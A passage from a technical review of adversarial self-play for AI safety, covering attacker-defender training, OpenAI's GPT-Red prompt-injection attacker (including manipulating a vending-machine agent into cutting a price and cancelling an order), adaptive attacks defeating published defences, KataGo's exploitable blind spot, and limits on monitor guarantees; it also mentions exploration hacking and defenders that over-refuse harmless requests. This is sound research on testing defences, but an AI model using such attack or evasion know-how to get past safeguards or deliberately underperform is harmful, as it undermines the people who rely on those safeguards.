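The next table combines two published comparisons, both with Qwen2.5 7B as the defender. In each, the figures for the older methods come from an earlier paper. The untrained model scores differently in the two comparisons, so figures from one can't be compared directly with figures from the other.

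| Comparison | Method | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Jailbreak templates that succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |
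| Yu and colleagues | None | 70.1% | 32.7% | 94.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 32.3% | 90.4% |
| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 4.3% | 94.5% |
| | DACE | 6.8% | 0.6% | 94.0% |

AdvGame's defender was the safest in the first comparison, but it failed to answer almost a fifth of the harmless requests. AdvGRPO gave less protection with little loss of helpfulness, and a larger attacker produced a safer defender. Self-RedTeam barely reduced the success rate of jailbreak templates in either comparison, whereas Liu and colleagues had measured a fall from 39% to 22% for the same model. This gap between evaluations makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

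All the methods that Yu and colleagues compared remain vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten planned strategies worked. By that measure, attacks succeeded for 95% of harmful requests against the untrained model, 85% against MAGIC's defender and 79% against DACE's.

### Self-play at the scale of a frontier model

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes a much larger run, aimed mainly at *prompt injection*. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker model, also called GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It could change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, roughly what a real attacker might control.

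In each round, GPT-Red receives a task, a defender and a goal, such as leaking private data. It tries attacks on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version. The training system rejects attacks that break the rules, inserts a valid attack into the defender's task and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models, making it the largest published safety run of its kind.

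GPT-Red trained against many defenders. In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Training against defenders with different strengths encouraged it to search for each one's particular weakness. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks found against one did not always work on the others. GRTS (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early population method for red-teaming, was also designed to produce varied attackers, but at a far smaller scale.

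OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it couldn't test its attack on the target, and much better when it could. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the human red-teamers or GPT-5.5. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red also manipulated a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, getting it to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. *GPT-Red* notes that people may still find kinds of attack that the model would miss.

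OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded less than 4% of the time. Resistance to attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning rose from 5% for GPT-5.1 to 96% for GPT-5.6. On sets of attacks and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. After correcting one grading error, researchers found that none of the competition's human-written attacks had worked.

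These results show that a strong trained attacker is a useful source of training data, but they are not evidence of an equilibrium. GPT-Red learned against earlier models, so GPT-5.6 was not a player in that game. GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides this training. The success rate below 4% was measured using the attacker that supplied the training attacks, and the human attacks predate GPT-5.6, so neither test shows how the model would fare against a new attacker that adapts to it.

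*GPT-Red* also acknowledges that its attacker had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks that seek prohibited content. GPT-5.6's resistance to prompt injection is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to the last two, which most of the smaller experiments in this section focus on.

### When one model plays both roles

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains one set of weights on both the attacker's and the defender's rewards, and argues that this forces the model into an equilibrium between inventive attacks and robust defence. But *The Attacker in the Mirror* showed that the two roles' gradients can cancel before the model reaches an equilibrium.

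Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play avoids this interference. It freezes the original model and gives each role its own small set of additional weights. Updating the defender then leaves the attacker's weights unchanged, although it still affects which attacks earn a reward. La Malfa and colleagues extended the method to attacks that split a harmful request over several turns. For their Qwen model, the added weights amount to 0.2–0.3% of the original number.

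| Success rate of attacks on held-out requests | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker against original defender | 17% | 63% |
| Trained attacker against original defender | 29% | 74% |
| Original attacker against trained defender | 8% | 49% |

Attackers and defenders both improved, but the defenders also refused more harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rate of such refusals rose from 1.4% to 6.7% for Qwen and from 0.1% to 10.6% for Gemma. These results compare trained players with untrained ones, so they don't measure how much of the improvement came from separating the weights.

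### Unstable training and repetitive attacks

The choice of training algorithm also matters. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several outputs for the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Paulus and colleagues found it unstable for attacker-defender training and instead used a method based on preferences between outputs. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports stable runs with GRPO in a different set-up, where the attacker first trains alone, the two players then alternate every ten steps, and the algorithm normalises each type of reward separately.

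Removing any one of these features left training stable but made the defender less safe on average. Without the attacker's head start, the success rate of disguised harmful requests rose from 22% to 32%, and results varied much more between runs. A defender can easily deflect an untrained attacker, and once it deflects every attack, neither player gets much feedback. "Stable" here means that the defender stayed helpful throughout training, which doesn't show that an attacker had nothing left to gain.

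Even in the stable runs, the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings. The researchers tried to preserve variety by making the attacker's word choice more random. One method helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another kept the wording varied, but the attacker still mostly used the same strategy.

The attacker's reward encourages this collapse. Against a fixed defender, the best response is to use whichever attack works most often, and an attacker rewarded only for success earns nothing extra for varying its attacks. An equilibrium may require the attacker to mix many attacks, but each update improves its results only against the current defender.

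*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the effect with different models. Tava measured how much eight attacks on the same request differed in meaning. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, this difference had fallen by 37–39% in all three runs. Meanwhile, the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% to 63% of successful attacks.

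Some of the decline in variety came from attacks getting longer, but among attacks of similar length, variety still fell by 28–32%. Tava decided to end training after seeing interim results, which makes the statistical margins too optimistic. Tava ran no comparison with a frozen defender, so the experiment can't show whether training the defender reduced the collapse or worsened it. Liu and colleagues found more variety when the defender trained too. However, OpenAI's preliminary runs often collapsed even though their single defender was learning, so training the defender does not reliably prevent collapse.

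### Attackers that weaken and defenders that forget

Yu and colleagues define two failures that can reinforce each other. To measure *strategy collapse*, they sort attacks by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. Collapse occurs when the entropy of the attacks' distribution over the 120 combinations falls below a chosen fraction of its maximum. To measure *adversarial forgetting*, they replay attacks that once worked and check whether these now succeed more often than they did at the time. A defender trained against only one kind of attack can lose its resistance to others, and the attacker can then return to them.

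MAGIC tested its attacker against four models that were not used in its training. The attacker succeeded 33% of the time before training and 44% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning, but only 14% after 300 steps. A low success rate late in training could therefore mean that the attacker is weak rather than that the defender is strong.

DACE addresses both failures. Its attacker earns a bonus for using cells of the grid that are rare among past successes. DACE measures this bonus relative to the largest gain in evenness that any single new attack could bring, so the bonus doesn't shrink as the archive of successful attacks grows.

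The defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and attacks from the archive. For each archived attack, DACE keeps a count of successes and failures and estimates the probability that it still works. One success in one trial gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1, because a single trial is weak evidence. Old counts lose weight every round as the defender changes. Sampling favours attacks that probably still work, but it also revisits some whose status is uncertain.

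With these changes, the attacker's success rate against the four unfamiliar models rose to 68% after 300 steps. Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against later defenders less than 2% of the time, so the defender had kept its resistance to them.

The evidence on collapse is less clear. Late in training, DACE's attacker used 88% of the grid's cells, compared with 46% for MAGIC's. But the entropy of its attacks was 72% of the maximum, compared with 71% for MAGIC's, so the two attackers were almost equally concentrated by Yu and colleagues' own definition. DACE's attacker tried many more strategies but rarely used most of the additional ones. The archive that the defender trained on was more even, with an entropy of 90% of the maximum.

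Neither pair had reached an equilibrium in attack success. DACE's final attacker beat its own defender 5.3% of the time, while the untrained attacker beat the same defender 10.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues take the 5.3% figure as a sign of a strong defender, which is reasonable given how well the attacker did against other models. But if the attacker's payoff were its success rate on these test prompts, it would gain 5 percentage points by returning to its untrained strategy, which rules out an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 0.05. For MAGIC, the gain would be 6.7 points. The actual training rewards include other terms, so these figures are only a rough guide.

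### Do shrinking gains show convergence?

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) interpret their results in *CHASE* as convergence. Their attacker rewrites harmful requests without having seen any examples of jailbreaks. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting a detailed and convincing answer and one for keeping the original intent, so it can't score well by asking for something harmless. In each round, they train the attacker against the current defender, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and then train the defender on the attacks that worked.

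Each defender was tested with five attack methods it had not trained on. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model answers and how specific and convincing the answer is.

| | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the five other attack methods | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |
| Reduction since the start | – | 43% | 66% | 76% |
| Score of the trained attacker | – | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
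| Trained attacker's prompts not refused | – | 51% | 62% | 76% |

The total reduction grew by 43 percentage points in the first round, 23 in the second and 10 in the third. Markasserithodi and colleagues call this pattern "the characteristic signature of a converging adversarial game". But the gains have to shrink eventually, because the total can't exceed 100%. Even a defender that kept improving at the same rate, removing 43% of the remaining score every round, would show gains of 43, 25 and 14 points, close to the actual figures.

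Slower progress by the defender would not show that the game had reached an equilibrium, because the defender learns from the attacker's successes and stops improving if the attacker stops finding good attacks. The trained attacker's score halved in the second round and then barely moved. The attacker got past refusals more often, but the answers it obtained were less specific and convincing. This could mean that the defender had few serious weaknesses left or that the attacker could no longer find them.

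One comparison suggests that serious weaknesses remained. On BeaverTails, one of the two sets of test questions, the third-round attacker scored 0.128. PAIR, an older method that revises its prompts after each refusal, scored 0.305 against the second-round defender and 0.218 against the third-round one. PAIR can make several attempts, while the trained attacker makes only one rewrite, so PAIR's higher scores don't prove that a better strategy existed within the training game. Training a new attacker against the final defender would test this more directly.

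A defender can look almost secure against the attack it trained on and remain vulnerable to others. When Markasserithodi and colleagues replaced their attacker's rewrites with attacks from PAIR during training, the defender cut PAIR's score by 72–87%, but its average reduction across all five attack methods was only 29%, compared with 43% for the original first-round defender.

The first-round defender also became much less useful. In one test, it answered all 100 ordinary questions but only 44% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Its reinforcement learning stage used only harmful prompts and gave no reward for complying, and harmless questions appeared only in a later supervised stage. Attack scores may therefore have fallen partly because the defender moved towards refusing everything, which is an equilibrium when the attacker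 sends only harmful prompts.

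## Measuring how far a trained model is from equilibrium

Most experiments so far have tested a trained model on fixed benchmarks or against the opponent it trained with. Neither test measures exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent would gain. Developers can test this more directly by freezing the model, training a new opponent against it and measuring how well that opponent does.

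### A test that can only find faults

In a symmetric game, such as self-play on preferences, the value is a win rate of one half. If a new opponent beats the frozen model 80% of the time, the model's exploitability is at least 0.3. It may be higher, because a better opponent might win 95% of the time. If the new opponent wins only half the time, the lower bound is zero, which already holds for every model. That result is evidence of robustness only if the opponent was good at finding weaknesses.

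When the value of the game is unknown, developers can compare the new opponent's payoff against the frozen model with the old opponent's. The increase is a lower bound on ε for the trained pair. If the game isn't zero-sum, they should reward the new opponent only for lowering the frozen model's payoff, since an opponent with other goals may ignore the model's worst weakness.

AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes the same test for exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reinforce. But the new opponent might avoid such strategies too, so AISI also suggests estimating how much a model should be able to explore by sampling many attempts from a trusted model and keeping the best.

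Measurements that are easier to collect give much weaker evidence that a model is near equilibrium. A flat training curve may mean that the players are cycling, that they have reached a local min-max point or that the opponent has stopped learning. A balanced win rate in self-play is even weaker evidence, because in a symmetric game any model scores exactly half against its own copy. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that always plays rock draws every game against its copy but loses every game to paper. *GPT-Red* calls its self-play "healthy and stable", meaning that the attackers kept adapting to their defenders, but large weaknesses could still remain.

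### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

Go is the clearest natural experiment because it is zero-sum and its rules decide the winner, with no judge to fool. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move.

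Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The adversary started from random weights and could make only legal moves. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and it used this to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training began against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

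The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this trick completely, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. Wang and colleagues then trained again, against the patched program, and found a different weakness. This second adversary used 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the unpatched program:

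| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, its exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. More search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

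The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, whereas KataGo beats professionals. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, shows a novice from the research team beating the adversary convincingly, although the adversary's search wrongly modelled him as a version of KataGo.

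Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even when the bot started with nine extra stones, an enormous advantage.

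### Defended programs lose too

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the new network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, according to the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

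In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences with newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own defence, after at least twice as much training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer.

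| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Final attacker from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
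| Nine-round defender | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 or more visits. Training the attack that doesn't use rings took 6% as much compute as training the program it beat. The figure was 26% for the final attacker from the nine rounds and less than 5% for the separately trained attacker.

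The nine rounds also show that a failed attack can be misleading. The ninth attacker beat all the earlier defenders, even when those defenders searched deeply, although the attackers from rounds five, six and eight had done relatively badly against theirs. A developer who stopped at one of those rounds might have declared success. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the last one. In each of the nine rounds, the defender learned to beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers.

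The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate levelled off at 4% against the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at the same number of visits. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

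Two news reports from 2026 show the same contrast between average strength and worst-case weakness. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is anecdotal, but it fits the expert's earlier nine-stone win.

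### Why strong self-play leaves holes

In self-play, a mistake hurts the program's results only when its copy exploits it. The copy misjudges the same positions, so neither side detects the threat when a ring forms. If this blind spot decided one self-play game in 100,000, correcting it would raise the program's win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little to have much effect on training. But an adversary that can steer most games towards a ring will almost certainly beat the program by exploiting the same mistake.

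The copy is also unlikely to discover the attack through small changes, because the attack takes many moves that are bad by ordinary standards, and a player that has learned only half of it plays worse. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing against a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration and may leave the program at a local equilibrium.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The vision transformer's losses show that convolutional networks aren't the cause, which leaves self-play or a more general limit of deep learning. The defended programs are some evidence for a general limit, because they trained on many ring positions and still failed when the attacker changed the ring's size or the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human player.

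Wang and colleagues contrast their result with two reasons for optimism about self-play: idealised versions provably converge to equilibrium, and some researchers had argued that rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players improve. KataGo is far stronger than human players but is still part of such a cycle. Population methods and the regularised methods used for Stratego might leave fewer exploitable weaknesses, but Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues left this for future work.

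### Published language-model defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated ones, and had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and gave the attackers large amounts of compute.

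| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate detector of attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Check that relies on information hidden from the attacker | 2 | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; the other failed in every case |

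These figures can't be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks differ, but they show that the original tests were weak evidence of robustness. For example, one defence trained on known attacks let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive attacks.

The defence that failed in every case used a detector trained with a min-max objective against simulated attackers. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, including from some adaptive attackers. Training in a game had made the detector robust to the simulated attackers and some others, but not to a stronger one. Nasr and colleagues draw a related lesson from image classifiers, where training gives meaningful robustness only if developers optimise the attacks during training, and then only against the kinds of attack they used.

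Automated attackers miss weaknesses too. On a selected subset of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. These results predate GPT-5.6 and other models trained on much stronger attacks, so the rates may not apply to them.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a test of whether models would reveal secrets. An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks, was ordinary software that checked each response before the user saw it.

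*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to each defence, found that the most resistant systems restrict where an AI agent's tools may get their inputs. These restrictions remove some of the attacker's options, so their protection doesn't depend on the model having learned an equilibrium strategy.

### How many queries a guarantee can take

More testing can raise the lower bound, but it may never produce a guarantee. La Malfa and colleagues prove this for a monitor that stores N earlier pieces of a conversation. When a new prompt arrives, any subset of those pieces might combine with it to complete something harmful. The monitor can check one subset at a time, and checking one gives no information about the others.

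Even if every subset but one has been checked and found harmless, the last could still be harmful, so certainty requires all 2ᴺ checks. A randomised method that may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least a third as many checks on average in the worst case. For 40 pieces, 2ᴺ is about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35 years at 1,000 checks per second.

The result depends on the lack of structure. For example, if adding pieces can never make a harmful combination harmless, one check of the full set is enough. Real harmful requests have some structure, but testers often don't know what it is.

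A second theorem connects testing to helpfulness. Suppose five of 100 known request fragments are harmful in combination, the tester doesn't know which five, and each test conversation can contain at most ten fragments. There are about 75 million possible sets of five, and one conversation covers at most 252 of them. The tester therefore needs at least 284,000 conversations to identify the harmful set with 95% probability.

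With only 30,000 tests, a monitor that has to catch the harmful set with 95% probability must also refuse at least 75% of the harmless sets, averaged over the possible harmful sets. Longer tests can remove the problem. If a conversation could contain 99 fragments, 100 tests that each leave out a different fragment would be enough.

Good average performance is much easier to achieve. According to another bound from La Malfa and colleagues, about 7,200 random labelled conversations are enough to learn, with 95% confidence, a rule for these fragments that is wrong at most 1% of the time. But the learning method they analyse never raises a false alarm, so all its errors are missed dangers, which an attacker can search for.

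### What developers can report instead

Since nobody can compute a language model's exact exploitability, a developer can report the largest gain that attackers found within a stated budget. The budget should cover training compute, the number of queries, the number of attempts and what the attacker knows about the defence. Tseng and colleagues similarly define one kind of robustness as the compute needed to train an attacker that wins. Stating the budget also helps distinguish exploits that take few resources to find from the imperfections every program has. Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every Go program is exploitable by some opponent, but KataGo's weakness stands out because a player that loses to amateurs can exploit it.

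Results at a single budget are weak evidence about larger budgets, so the trend matters too. *GPT-Red*, for example, plots attack success against the number of queries. If the best attacker's gain is still rising at the largest budget, the true exploitability is probably well above the reported figure. If the gain has levelled off, the attacker may have found the worst weakness or may be stuck, as in rounds five, six and eight of the Go experiment. Training new attackers from different starting points and with different methods helps to distinguish these two cases. Against the nine-round defender, one attacker's win rate had levelled off at 4% at 4,096 visits, while another attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, where the defender should have been harder to beat.

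At least some of the attackers should have played no part in training. Paulus and colleagues tested their Qwen defender this way. Their own trained attacker succeeded 11% of the time, and two outside methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7% and 10% of the time. A third outside method, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded 25% of the time. The highest rate gives the tightest lower bound on exploitability, so testing with only the trained attacker would have understated that bound by more than half.

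Evaluations also need to account for random variation and grading errors. If an attacker loses all 50 games, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true win rate is still nearly 6%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automated graders can be fooled. Evaluations of defenders should report the rate of unnecessary refusals alongside the attack results.

The budget should also reflect that attackers share what they find. The ring attack took about 2,200 GPU-days to discover, but a Go expert could then learn it from game records, and other players have used it against several top programs. For a widely used model, the budget should therefore be closer to the combined resources of all its attackers than to those of a single attacker.
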